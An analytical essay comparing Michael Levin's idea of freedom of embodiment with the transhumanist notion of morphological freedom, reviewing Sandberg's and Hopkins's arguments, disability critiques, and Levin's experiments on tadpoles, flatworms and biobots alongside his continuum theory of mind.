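# Michael Levin's freedom of embodiment and the moral status of hybrid minds

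## Max More and Anders Sandberg on the right to change one's body

Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells cooperate to build and repair bodies. He expects biotechnology and artificial intelligence to produce a very wide range of bodies and minds, many of them mixing evolved tissue with engineered parts and software. He concludes that sentient beings should be free to choose the bodies they live in, which he calls freedom of embodiment, and that whether a being matters morally can no longer depend on whether it is human or machine, natural or artificial. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people past their biological limits, have defended something close to freedom of embodiment since the early 1990s under the name "morphological freedom". Many of the arguments for and against Levin's version first came up in debates over theirs.

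### Some terms

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A dog has this status, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a bicycle wrongs at most its owner. Personhood, which can be moral or legal, is a higher standing that carries full rights and responsibilities. Dogs lack it, but an adult who can sign a contract and stand trial for fraud is a person in both senses.

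A negative right protects a person from interference but doesn't entitle them to help. Freedom of speech, for example, bars a government from closing a newspaper but doesn't require an editor to print a reader's letter.

Strictly, a chimera is an organism made of cells from different sources, such as a leukaemia patient whose blood comes from a donor's transplanted marrow. Levin uses the word more broadly to include mixtures of living and engineered parts. A hybrid mind is one whose working parts are a mixture of evolved tissue, engineered devices and software. A modest present-day example is a person with Parkinson's disease whose brain implant senses nearby activity and uses software to adjust its own stimulation.

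### From an ability to a right

The term "morphological freedom" comes from Max More, the philosopher who headed the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation. More (2001) compiled a glossary that defines it as the "ability to alter bodily form at will" through surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology or uploading (transferring a personality from a brain to a computer). In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More cites his own 1993 article for the idea, but his glossary entry is dated April 1992.

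An ability is a fact about what technology lets people do, so a government could ban every procedure on More's list without contradicting the definition. More also champions the freedom, and he describes a view of moral status that anticipates Levin's second conclusion. He writes that transhumanists typically give similar status to beings with similar levels of sentience, sapience and personhood, whether they are humans, animals, cyborgs, machine intelligences or aliens. He reports this as a common position without arguing for it, and adds that transhumanists disagree about its basis.

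Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the ability into a right. He did it in a talk at a transhumanist conference in Berlin in June 2001. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, the printed text of that talk, builds the right up from others that most liberals already accept:

1. People have a right to life, meaning a right that others not prevent them from surviving. They also have a right to seek happiness, since there is not much point in a freedom to live that leaves out any chance of a happy life.
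2. Both of these require liberty. To survive, people must be free to act in their own interest, and because they differ over what happiness is, they must be free to pursue different versions of it. Even people who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, which is a reason to let them try different routes.
3. Liberty requires a right to one's own body. Whoever can threaten a person's body can dictate what that person does, and whoever can alter it can interfere directly with the pursuit of happiness.
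4. Liberty and the right to one's body together give a right to modify that body. If someone's happiness takes dyed hair or a change of sex, a ban on either blocks the pursuit of it.

Sandberg also argues that because thinking is something bodies do, freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity. A ban on changing the brain would therefore prevent people from reaching some mental states.

Each step in the argument depends on what a person needs in order to enjoy some other right, so the conclusion can only be as strong as that need. The need for antibiotics is easy to show. The need for a forked tongue is harder to show, unless "happiness requires it" simply means "the person wants it", in which case the argument rests almost entirely on the right to seek happiness. Sandberg argues more cautiously in a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*,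 that if rights to life and liberty exist at all, they would tend to entail morphological freedom "to some degree".

That chapter also argues, more ambitiously, that nobody can take the freedom from a person without removing part of what makes them a person. Learning a skill changes the brain, so preventing all change would prevent learning, and people define themselves partly through what they do to their bodies. This is persuasive about self-change in general but less so about any particular technology, since a society could forbid brain surgery on healthy people and still allow piano lessons.

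### The health official

Sandberg thought the most compelling argument for the right might be that it protects people from coercion. He imagines a country with a national health service in the near future, when doctors can restore function to many disabled people. An official looking at the budget sees disability as an expensive "lifestyle" and a cure as a way to save money, and believes that enforcing the cure would benefit society. Many disabled people would gladly take it. Others have put enormous effort into living with their bodies and see their disability as part of who they are, so even the suggestion of a cure can feel to them like an attack on their dignity.

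Sandberg thinks a ban on compulsory treatment is better than nothing but would still let the official pressure people in other ways, such as publicly calling those who turn down the cure irresponsible and wasteful. He also doubts that rules based on fear would last, because people fear new procedures less as they become familiar. He thinks a right that protects both people who want to change and people who don't would keep its supporters. And he would rather have individuals make the mistakes than governments, because a government's bad decision about bodies affects everyone under it instead of one person.

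Sandberg's argument has a gap, because a right against interference does not obviously forbid an official to stop paying for carers and wheelchairs and offer a free cure instead. The official has not touched anyone's body. To prevent this, Sandberg needs the legal protection against discrimination that he also asks for. That protection goes some way beyond a right to be left alone, and it might still not oblige the state to keep paying.

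### What Sandberg sets aside

Sandberg is still explicit that the right is negative. If he wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to help. Compassion might create a duty to help, but the right itself does not. In the later chapter he restates this in terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, describing morphological freedom as a liberty to do certain things with one's body, together with a claim that others not interfere. In 2001 he held that no social circumstances could justify overruling the right, but in the chapter he softens this by allowing other moral duties to limit the liberty.

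The talk deals only with informed, consenting adults. Sandberg sets aside mentally ill people, "pre-persons" (which he doesn't define, though he mentions embryos shortly afterwards) and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. He argues that every ethical system has "messy borderlands", and that people should judge a principle by how well it works in general and how little contrivance it needs to cover special cases.

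That is a fair reply to anyone who would reject the whole freedom because of the hard cases, but changing someone's motives is hardly a borderline case. Consent justifies a change because it expresses what the person wants. A treatment that changes what a person wants may also make them glad to have had it, so their satisfaction afterwards proves little. Sandberg insists in the same talk that no line divides the body from the mind. If he is right, many ordinary-looking bodily changes will also shift people's motives slightly, and the exception will start to apply to changes the freedom is meant to protect.

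### Three groundings and what each forbids

By the later chapter, Sandberg had accepted that a right alone gives little help in judging limits, so he turned to the philosopher Patrick Hopkins. In *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?* (2008), Hopkins worries that people now call almost anything they want a right, with no agreed test for telling rights from desires. Anyone who wants enhancement to count as a fundamental right therefore has to argue for it, and Hopkins finds three ways to do so: by appealing to autonomy, interests or human nature.

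Autonomy is the popular basis for a right to enhance oneself, and Hopkins thinks it is the weakest. An appeal to bare choice supports a right to impair oneself just as well, so it doesn't explain why enhancement deserves protection. He compares it to a teenager's demand to stay out late. Earlier philosophers tied autonomy to reason and practical judgement, and Sandberg notes that this stricter notion rules out changes that undermine autonomy itself. An implant that left its owner unable to refuse an order would be a clear example.

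Hopkins prefers to base the right on interests, meaning the things people need for a life worth having, such as life, health, bodily integrity, play, friendship and knowledge. The right would then exclude changes that defeat the interests of the person making them. Sandberg's example is someone who wishes to lower their own cognitive capacity permanently, which is against their interests in nearly all cases. Entirely new senses are harder to justify by interests. Todd Huffman had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and could then feel the fields around motors and live cables, but he expected no practical use for it. Sandberg can include such cases only by appealing to curiosity or a need to explore.

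Hopkins points out that transhumanists, and not only conservatives, believe in a biologically grounded human nature; otherwise there would be little reason to alter people biologically. Many transhumanists also place the drive to change oneself at the core of that nature, an idea Sandberg traces to the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola. It follows, a little paradoxically, that people may change almost anything about themselves, but nobody may remove the capacity for self-change.

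Sandberg does not choose between the three, and the choice affects his own best example. If the right exists to serve interests, and health is one of them, then the official can argue that the cure serves the patient better than the refusal does. The official might still lose, because bodily integrity and autonomy are also among those interests. But the patient's refusal would then be one consideration among several, whereas in 2001 Sandberg treated it as decisive.

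The chapter also describes two practical limits. On safety, Sandberg cares less about the size of a risk than about whether the person handles it responsibly. He suggests asking whether they would still want the procedure if a medical professional could carry it out with complete pain relief. He also expects people to limit themselves. He cites a 2008 survey by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin in which 35 to 54 per cent of students said they would enhance traits such as reflexes or rote memory, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. This is some evidence that people protect the traits they identify with. But the students were answering questions about enhancements they had never tried, so the survey only weakly supports a forecast about people with much greater power to change themselves.

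### Is a right to be left alone enough?

Gregor Wolbring and Dale Carrico both argued that the negative right is too weak. Wolbring (2008), in *The Politics of Ableism*, uses "ableism" for the beliefs and practices through which people understand themselves and others in terms of the abilities they value. As Sandberg describes the objection, the most able members of a society tend to set its standard of ability, and a right to be left alone lets them pull away from everyone else while only altruism protects those who stay different. Carrico argued that basing the freedom on self-ownership lets some group present its own conventions as natural facts. He also argued that the idea is biased towards intervening in bodies, which narrows the ways of life it would protect, and that real consent requires material conditions such as trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and universal healthcare.

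Sandberg replies that this is largely the old dispute between liberals and social democrats over who should pay for what, and that his critics agree with him about what morphological freedom is but want a stronger version. That seems about right for Wolbring's complaint about support, but not for Carrico's point about consent. Sandberg himself restricted the 2001 argument to informed, consenting adults, so whether a person who accepts an implant to keep a job has consented is a question about his own definition, regardless of one's views on the welfare state, and he does not answer it.

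### Disability

Some disability advocates instead object that transhumanists look down on disabled bodies. In *New Chapter Published*, a notice of an essay on enhancement and disability, Hall (2019) calls transhumanist arguments for radical enhancement "inimical to disability justice projects" because they rely on denigrating disabled lives. Sandberg replies that a freedom to choose one's body must include different kinds of bodies. No body can be best in every respect, so there is no single "supernormality" for everyone to converge on.

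This is a good defence of the concept, but it does not show that other transhumanists hold to that concept. *Disabled Body‐Minds in Hostile Environments*, a disability studies paper, quotes Hugh Herr, an amputee and MIT professor whom it describes as a transhumanist, hoping for a future in which disability is "no longer a common life experience".

Bradshaw and ter Meulen (2010), in *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability*, describe a disagreement within transhumanism between Sandberg and James Hughes over whether disabled people have an obligation to enhance themselves. They also distinguish society's responsibility for impairments from its responsibility not to abandon disadvantaged members. Wolf Schweitzer, an arm amputee who writes about prostheses, identifies two dangers in a 2014 discussion of their paper. A society that only respects people's choices may abandon those who need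 help, while help based on society's own idea of a good body can become pressure. People, including sighted teachers of partially sighted pupils, are also bad at imagining life in a different body, so refusing or removing a technology has to be a real option.

Sandberg addresses the pressure well. He defends the right not to change, and he notes that a duty to become posthuman would put the hesitant person in the wrong and so could not support the kind of freedom he wants. He says little of use about abandonment. His later chapter cites Bradshaw and ter Meulen only in a footnote, as a source on the differences among transhumanists.

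### Equality and future generations

In 2001 Sandberg responded to the worry that a free market in body modification would split society into haves and have-nots. He argued that technology gets cheaper relative to wages and spreads faster than it used to, so the answer to unequal access is wider use, not restriction. This assumes that body modifications will get cheaper too, and he supports it with the record of technology in general, not medicine in particular.

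Steve Fuller, a social epistemologist at the University of Warwick, argues that morphological freedom could remove the mutual need that makes a social contract reasonable, a problem that cheap technology would not solve. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, Fuller (2016) argues that John Locke's idea of the person assumed a rough natural equality. People have different strengths, but they are about equally powerful and vulnerable, so they need each other. One article of the Transhumanist Bill of Rights, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, already includes cyborgs and "sentient artificial intelligences" among those entitled to morphological freedom. The presidential candidate Zoltan Istvan took the Bill to the US Capitol in December 2015.

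Fuller's own example is uploaded people. Simulating one human would take far more energy than a living brain uses, but a single computer running a thousand similar minds might use no more than one living person. To decide how much of a society's resources or vote the thousand should get, Fuller is tempted by the rule of the British music charts, where 100 streams count as one download. The right Sandberg defends doesn't settle the question, because it protects each individual and presupposes that everyone can tell how many individuals there are.

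Future generations get the least attention. On germline changes, which alter genes that pass to descendants, Sandberg argues that technologies spread in much less time than a human generation, so an early advantage need not become hereditary. This again addresses inequality, but there is also a worry about consent, because a parent who edits an embryo changes somebody else's body. Sandberg comes close to addressing this when he discusses a UNESCO declaration that, on his reading, gives children a right to be born with an unmodified genome. He points out that surgeons already operate on fetuses with certain congenital defects, which changes the future person far more than any genetic modification possible at the time. So people accept some changes without consent for the sake of a child's health. But the parent's morphological freedom cannot justify these changes, since every step of Sandberg's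 derivation concerns a person's right over his or her own body. An engineer who designs a new kind of being from scratch is in the same position as the parent, but has less experience to draw on.

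## Levin's experiments on altered bodies and his argument that minds form a continuum

For more than a decade, Levin's laboratory has put organs in unusual places and grown new kinds of bodies from ordinary cells. Levin uses the results to argue that minds adapt readily to bodies that evolution did not produce, and that no sharp line separates things with minds from things without. The experiments mostly concern how well living tissue adapts, and none measures sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain.

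### Eyes on tails

In 2013 Levin and Douglas Blackiston, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, gave frog tadpoles eyes far from their heads. Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without Connection to Brain* (2013) describes how the team took the tissue that develops into an eye from donor embryos, grafted it near the rear of other embryos and removed the recipients' own eyes. They worked with 134 tadpoles, according to Live Science's *Whoa! Mutant Tadpoles Sprout Eyeballs on Their Tails*. The grafts grew into eyes, and some connected to the spinal cord, but none sent nerves to the brain. A computer then tracked the tadpoles in dishes lit partly red and partly blue and used mild shocks to teach them to avoid red.

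Just over 19 per cent of the tadpoles with spinal connections learned the task. Eyeless tadpoles and tadpoles that received no shocks did not. So a minority of brains used visual signals from the tail end of the body.

A follow-up found weaker results. In *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017) reported that 76 per cent of normal tadpoles learned to avoid red, compared with 5 per cent of blinded tadpoles without a graft and 11 per cent of those with a grafted eye. The difference between the two blinded groups could easily be due to chance. The team then treated some tadpoles with zolmitriptan, an approved migraine drug, which made many of the grafted eyes send nerves throughout the trunk and tail fin. Eight of the 24 tadpoles with this extensive nerve growth learned to avoid red, a clearly higher rate than among blinded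 tadpoles without grafts.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the paper that sets out his theory of mind, Levin (2022) writes that tadpoles with eyes on their tails are "still readily able to perform visual learning tasks". "Readily" is too strong, since two-thirds of them failed even with the drug. The experiments show that a vertebrate brain can sometimes adapt to a new body within one lifetime, without generations of selection for that body. They cannot establish whether the tadpoles consciously experienced red light.

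### Memories that outlast a brain

Planarian flatworms can regrow a lost head, brain included, in a week or two. Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, tested whether a memory could survive this. They kept some worms for ten days in dishes with a rough floor and others in smooth dishes, and fed both groups. Later they put each worm in a rough dish with a smear of liver under a bright light, which flatworms normally avoid, and timed how long it took to settle by the food. Worms familiar with the rough floor were quicker: two weeks after training, 84 per cent of them settled within eight minutes, compared with 67 per cent of the others.

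The team then cut the heads off newly trained worms and waited for the heads to regrow. At first the memory seemed to have gone, because both groups took about ten minutes to settle. The groups differed only after every worm had eaten one meal in the rough dish. Four days after that meal, 79.5 per cent of the previously trained worms settled within eight minutes, against 64.5 per cent of the others (p = 0.013). Psychologists accept faster relearning as a sign of memory, so this is evidence that some memory survived, but the effect is modest. Shomrat and Levin concede that changes in nerves outside the brain might contribute to it.

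Later evidence is mixed. Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026), in *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, used sugar to train 15 worms to prefer a smooth surface, then cut each worm in two. Half an hour after the researchers put the pieces on a rough surface, 27 of the 30 had moved to the smooth side, compared with only 4 of 20 pieces from untrained worms. At least 12 of the 15 brainless tails must therefore have kept the preference.

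Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, tested whether worms learn that a light predicts a shock, repeating the kind of experiment that made flatworm memory famous in the 1950s and 1960s. They found no learning in either species. When three people scored the same videos, all three agreed on only 28 per cent of the contractions that any of them had marked, which is worrying because the older studies relied on scoring by eye. These results don't refute Shomrat and Levin, who used a different species, a different task and computer tracking, but they do weaken the older work that Shomrat and Levin were building on.

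If the memory result holds up, an animal can retain some of what it learned after losing the tissue it used to learn it. Shomrat and Levin have in mind a human patient with decades of memories whose doctors repopulate a degenerating brain with new cells grown from stem cells.

### Bodies with no ancestors

A biobot is a small self-moving construct made from living cells. In 2020 Levin and his collaborators presented the first xenobots, which they sculpted from the cells of frog embryos. Later versions form without sculpting. Skin-forming tissue cut from an embryo closes into a ball within about half an hour, and by the third day it grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that let it swim. It then lives for nine or ten days on the yolk in its cells. Its genes are unaltered, but *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* reports that cells freed in this way change which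 genes they use. *Wetware network-based AI*, a 2026 paper, says that xenobots show collective action, regeneration and a memory of their surroundings without a nervous system.

Embryonic frog cells are unusually adaptable, so it was unclear whether adult human cells could do anything similar. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, showed that they could. They grew single airway cells from adult donors in a thick gel. Each cell multiplied into a ball with its cilia on the inside, where they could not propel it. When the team dissolved the gel and moved the balls into a thinner liquid, the cilia came to face outwards and many of the balls, which the team called anthrobots, began to swim within a week.

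About half of the 2,281 balls the researchers followed never moved. The swimmers mostly kept to one style, such as circles or straight lines. An anthrobot that was circling had a 92 per cent chance of still circling in the next 30 seconds. Swimming style also correlated with body shape. In a sample of about 30, most of the straight swimmers had one body type and most of the circlers had another.

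In the most surprising experiment, the team scratched a gap in a sheet of human neurons and laid a clump of fused anthrobots across it. In five of ten trials, the clump stayed attached to both sides for three days, and in all five, neurons grew across the gap beneath it, as densely as in the undamaged tissue. A piece of gel laid over a scratch had no such effect. The researchers placed the clumps by hand and do not yet know what makes the neurons grow, so it is too early to call the anthrobots healers. They also leave open whether anthrobots have preferences or can learn.

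Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, found that anthrobots can repair themselves, and that forming one changes the cells' gene expression and lowers their epigenetic age, an estimate of age from chemical marks on DNA. Cells with the same human genome can evidently form either the lining of a windpipe or a small swimming anthrobot, depending on their surroundings.

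Neither kind of biobot has nerve cells. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added some by inserting clumps of immature frog nerve cells into balls of embryonic skin before the balls closed. The cells matured into active neurons and grew branches towards the surface. The resulting "neurobots" swam along more complex paths than ordinary biobots (p = 0.039), and 1 of 47 stayed still throughout, compared with 6 of 48 ordinary ones.

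It is less clear whether the neurons steered the biobots. Biobots with an implant of non-neural cells also swam in somewhat more complex paths, though not significantly so, and neurobots with more nerve growth did not swim in more complex paths than other neurobots. A test with a drug that causes seizures in animals gave better evidence. The drug simplified the paths of 14 of 16 ordinary biobots but made those of most neurobots more complex. But the neurons might have acted indirectly, by changing the other cells on the surface. The work is still an impressive demonstration of plasticity, because neurons assembled themselves into a working network inside a body that no animal has ever had.

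### Levin's theory of mind

A biologist studying a newly discovered frog can start from what other frogs do, but a neurobot has no related species to compare it with. Levin designed his framework, TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere), for cases like this. He argues that cognition comes in many kinds and degrees, with no bright line between true cognition and "just physics". He also argues that cognition can occur in any material, that both evolution and engineering can produce it, and that experiments, not definitions, should settle how much of it a system has. He uses "cognition" broadly, for any computation between perception and action that lets a system draw on its past and prepare for its future.

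To compare very different systems, he arranges them along an "axis of persuadability", according to what best changes their behaviour:

- To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts, which takes detailed knowledge of how they work.
- A thermostat has a target. Anyone who can reset the target can ignore how the heating reaches it.
- A trainer can use rewards to teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, without knowing anything about its neurons.
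- A good argument can change an adult human's plans and values, though the words carry almost no energy.

Experimenters find a system's place on the continuum by testing which approach lets them predict and control it best with the least effort. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams places it too high and doesn't help anyone repair it. Levin thinks biologists more often place systems too low, like someone trying to control a pigeon neuron by neuron. Computer models of gene networks, for instance, show simple forms of learning, so doctors might be able to "train" such networks with well-timed doses of drugs instead of rewiring them with gene therapy.

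That is a good reason to use the axis in a laboratory, but the methods that work on a system are weaker evidence of what goes on inside it. Levin says that a system at the top must comprehend arguments rather than just respond to them as triggers. If a system that comprehends arguments behaved the same as one that only responds to them as triggers, a test based on prediction and control could not tell them apart.

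His other measure is the "cognitive light cone", the largest span of space and time over which a system can pursue goals. The range of its senses doesn't count. A weather satellite photographs whole continents but has no goals for them. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient in its immediate surroundings and has very little memory. A rat can plan somewhat further, but it can't care about what will happen in the next town two months from now. Humans can spend their lives working towards things that will happen after they die.

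Levin's best example is salamander limb tissue, which falls between a single cell and a whole animal. When a salamander's limb is cut off at any point, the remaining tissue regrows the missing part and stops when the limb is complete. A single cell regulates conditions such as its own sugar level, and nothing in it alone corresponds to "one elbow, four fingers". The tissue corrects errors in the shape of the whole limb, over centimetres and weeks, so its light cone is far larger than that of any of its cells. On Levin's account, electrical signals between neighbouring cells combine their small goals into this larger one. He hopes people will eventually be able to set such goals with an "anatomical compiler", which would turn a drawing of a body into signals that make cells build it.

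### The argument from hybrids

Levin's main argument against a sharp line starts with a person whose brain drives a device such as a wheelchair through electrodes and a machine-learning chip. He calls this system 95 per cent human and 5 per cent robotic. At the other end is a robot with some cultured human brain cells on board, which is 5 per cent human and 95 per cent robotic. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

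1. If a sharp line divides true cognition from mere imitation, then it must fall somewhere in any series of small steps that leads from one to the other.
2. Engineers can build every mixture between the person and the robot.
3. No percentage of living cells is a convincing place for the line.
4. So there is no sharp line, and cognition is a matter of degree.

Levin's evidence doesn't fully support the second premise. He cites brain-controlled wheelchairs, animal brains connected to robots and a dish of neurons that learned to control a flight simulator, but nothing close to an even mixture of human and robot. But this matters little if such mixtures are possible in principle.

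The inference from the third premise to the conclusion is more doubtful. It resembles the sorites paradox, in which grains are removed from a heap of sand one at a time. No single removal seems to turn the heap into a non-heap, yet one grain is not a heap. So the lack of a sharp line doesn't show that the two ends of a continuum are alike. Levin can accept this, because he says there are major differences in cognitive function between systems.

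Levin has more trouble showing that the simplest systems must have at least a little of the cognition humans have. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald. Similarly, the boundary of cognition could be vague and a clock could still have no cognition at all. Levin also argues that real goals must have evolved from primitive versions of goals, and that a simple self-correcting circuit like a thermostat is the most likely candidate for one. But a precursor need not be a small amount of the thing it leads to. Some dinosaurs that could not fly at all had feathers long before any of their descendants flew.

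Another problem is that the percentages measure only the amount of material, while cognition may depend on how the material is organised. The cerebellum holds most of the neurons in a human brain, yet people born without one can talk and hold jobs. Damage to a much smaller region of the brainstem can leave someone permanently unconscious. So it matters a great deal which 5 per cent of a brain the robot has.

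Function can also change abruptly while the material changes gradually. If a government closes a country's roads one by one, people can still drive between any two towns for a long time, until one more closure cuts the country in half. Similarly, if some mental capacity depends on signals circulating among distant parts of the brain, replacing the tissue bit by bit might barely affect that capacity for a long time and then end it in a single step. The neurobots offer a small piece of real-life evidence against inferring function from the quantity of tissue, since the amount of nerve growth in them did not predict how they moved.

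Levin replies, in effect, that continuity is the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until there is evidence against it. He writes that transitions between levels of cognition "have not been shown to be binary or rapid" on the timescale of an individual's life. It is hard to believe that parents with no true cognition ever had a child with it, or that an embryo acquires preferences between one moment and the next. His opponents therefore have to explain where the jump comes and what causes it. Sharp transitions remain possible, and he says that new data should be able to change any estimate of a system's abilities.

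This position is reasonable but weaker than the conclusion he sometimes draws. He writes that "there is no such line" between human and robot, then adds in brackets that at least nobody has proposed a convincing one. Only the bracketed claim follows from his evidence. A failure to find sharp transitions would be stronger evidence if researchers had looked for them systematically, for example by testing whether learning appears gradually or suddenly as they add neurons to a biobot.

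### Do cells really have cognition?

Many biologists object to using the word "cognition" for cells and tissues. The classic statement of their caution is Morgan's Canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. It says that behaviour shouldn't be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. On this view, chemistry and feedback are enough to explain how a limb regrows, and talk of its "goals" is a metaphor.

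Levin answers that the Canon guards against only one of two errors. Researchers waste effort if they credit a system with too much mind, but if they credit it with too little, they never try the methods that work on systems that learn. He doesn't apply mental terms to everything. A thermos flask keeps hot things hot and cold things cold, but he refuses to say that it knows which to do, since that adds nothing to ordinary thermodynamics. A live mouse at the top of a hill is different, because nobody can use Newton's laws alone to predict where it will go.

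Other critics accept that living things have real motivation but say that software only imitates it. Levin asks them which living things they mean, and whether fish, single cells, or the mitochondria inside cells, which descend from independent organisms, really care about anything. His critics have no agreed answer. That is awkward for anyone who wants to use life as the dividing line, but it doesn't show that all of these things care.

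Barium makes flatworms' heads burst, but the worms grow new heads that tolerate it, by changing the activity of relatively few genes. Flatworms never encounter barium in nature, so Levin describes their cells as solving a new problem by searching through possible patterns of gene activity. A sceptic could say that barium triggers an old response to some similar stress. Levin suggests something close to this, but counts it as generalisation, which he regards as a mark of intelligence.

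The two sides may agree about everything the cells do and differ only over the word "cognition". Cells plainly have cognition in Levin's broad sense, but readers may also bring the word's ordinary associations to it. For example, he writes that a part of a stressed tissue "propagates its unhappiness outward" and that the signal is unpleasant for its neighbours. The biology he cites shows that stress signals spread and that cells respond to them, but this is not evidence that any cell is unhappy.

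Levin also concedes that other scientists can test his hypotheses about electrical signalling without believing in "minds everywhere". That makes the laboratory work easier to accept, but it also means that a successful experiment on limbs or biobots does little to confirm the wider theory. He is more careful about sentience than his vocabulary suggests. He ties it to the pursuit of goals, but accepts that outside observation can reveal only some aspects of it.

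## Levin's freedom of embodiment compared with morphological freedom

Levin treats freedom of embodiment as another name for morphological freedom, the transhumanists' idea. In the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he defends "morphological freedom (a.k.a., radical freedom of embodiment)" as a core right of sentient beings. The page is undated but replaces a 2012 version. A similar text, Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, includes a word that Levin says GPT-4 invented for him, so that text dates from 2023 or later.

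Levin spoke at the Imagining Summit, also known as the Artificiality Summit, on 13 October 2024, according to the list of talks in the Levin Lab's *Presentations*. The Lifeboat Foundation later reposted a description that sums up his vision there as "freedom of embodiment", though Levin never uses those words in the talk itself, *Embodied Minds*. He does use them in *Ethics and the New Biology*, a guest lecture to ethics undergraduates at Cornell on 26 April 2025. In January 2026 he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that people might one day want wings, tentacles or a third brain hemisphere. In an undated interview with Thought Economics, online by July 2026, he predicted "complete freedom of embodiment" within a couple of decades, with gills and wings for anyone who wants them.

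Freedom of embodiment means different things in these sources. On the laboratory's page it is a right, in the Cornell lecture it is mostly something technology will let people do, and in the interview it is a forecast. These claims need different arguments. Even if gills become available in the 2040s, a government could still ban them, and the forecast gives no reason why it shouldn't.

### From repair to choice

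Levin thinks that the electrical pattern across a tissue stores part of the shape its cells work towards, so changing the pattern changes what the cells build. His team injected RNA for a potassium channel into cells of a frog embryo, which set up the voltage pattern that normally marks the site of an eye. The animal grew an eye in its gut, partly from neighbouring cells that had not been injected. This doesn't always work, because the neighbours sometimes make the injected cells return to their original fate. The team has also changed the pattern in flatworms so that pieces cut from them grow two heads. Another change makes a worm grow the head of a different species, but the original shape returns after about 30 days.

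The anatomical compiler would extend this to any plant, animal or organ that a user could draw. The cells would do the construction themselves, so the compiler would not print tissue or edit genes. Levin believes it would end birth defects, traumatic injury, cancer and ageing. In the Cornell lecture he adds that "the exact same tools" could create any body a person wanted, perhaps one with extra arms or an infrared-sensitive eye on the back of the head.

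No such machine exists, and Levin said in 2024 that "we don't have anything remotely like this". The closest work in medicine is regrowing frog legs. Adult frogs normally scar over a lost leg, but after a 24-hour treatment they grew a new one over the next 18 months. Levin reports toes and a toenail within 45 days, and eventually a leg that could feel touch and that the frog used to swim. He and his Tufts colleague David Kaplan founded a company, Morphoceuticals, to try the method in rodents and then, they hope, in people. In January 2026 Levin still described human use as a hope, though "probably not that far off".

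Even complete success with legs would leave the compiler a long way off. On the Levin Lab page, Levin describes the leg signal as a trigger that means "build whatever goes here" and contains almost no detail about how to build it. The frog's cells already have a plan for a leg. Human cells have a plan for an arm, so this kind of trigger could in principle work for an extra arm, but they have no plan for a wing. Levin also concedes that nobody can tell in advance whether an embryo made of frog and axolotl cells will have legs. Biobots show that cells can form bodies without precedent, but researchers discovered the shapes of the self-assembling ones rather than specifying them beforehand.

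### Levin's reasons

One of his reasons is that nobody designed human bodies for the good of the people in them. Cosmic rays and other accidents altered the genes of distant ancestors, and evolution kept the changes that spread, so people now have back pain, heart disease and limits on their intelligence that serve no purpose of theirs. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present human body is sacred, but it doesn't show that changing the body will improve it. Levin himself suggested to Ferriss that mammals may scar instead of regrowing limbs because an injured early mammal would have died of blood loss or infection before a new leg grew. Sandberg also warns that evolved designs are hard to beat and that many enhancements involve trade-offs.

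The argument also applies to people's goals, because the same accidents shaped them. If the chance origin of a person's arms counts against keeping them, the chance origin of their wish for wings should count against acting on it. Levin would do better to say only that chance gives nobody a reason to keep a body, and that the reason to change it comes from the person's wishes.

Levin also argues that freedom of speech and action depends on the body and mind a person has. Sandberg derived the right to change one's body from rights to life and liberty, whereas Levin treats freedom of the body as the basis for other freedoms. Speech does depend on the body, since a stroke that destroys someone's speech can silence them more thoroughly than most censors. But this supports restoring speech much better than it supports growing tentacles. It also suggests more than a negative right, because leaving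 the stroke patient alone does not help them speak.

Delay also does harm. Levin says he receives about a dozen emails a day from people in extreme pain or illness. Young, healthy callers tell him to stop his frightening research, while people who are seriously ill, or whose children are, ask what is taking so long. He thinks people who call for caution often assume that everything is fine now. This is a strong argument for research on regeneration, but it adds little to the case for gills, because hardly anyone suffers for lack of them. A government could therefore speed up work on regeneration and take its time over gills. Levin replies that no principled line separates repair from enhancement, and that people already go beyond their natural state with glasses and antibiotics. He may be right, but some changes can still be more urgent than others.

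### Would larger minds care more?

Levin's most ambitious reason for supporting enhancement is that it could expand people's compassion. It could enlarge a person's cognitive light cone, the span of goals they can pursue, which he argues would let them care about more beings. By "care" he means working effectively for others' welfare, not feeling warmly toward them. Planning for the needs of a million strangers, for example, requires some way to keep track of them.

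But the light cone measures how large a being's goals are, not how kind they are. A general who plans to conquer a continent has a larger light cone than a nurse looking after a ward. Levin seems to accept this, because his proposed new definition of "human" lists a minimum of compassion separately from the right size of light cone.

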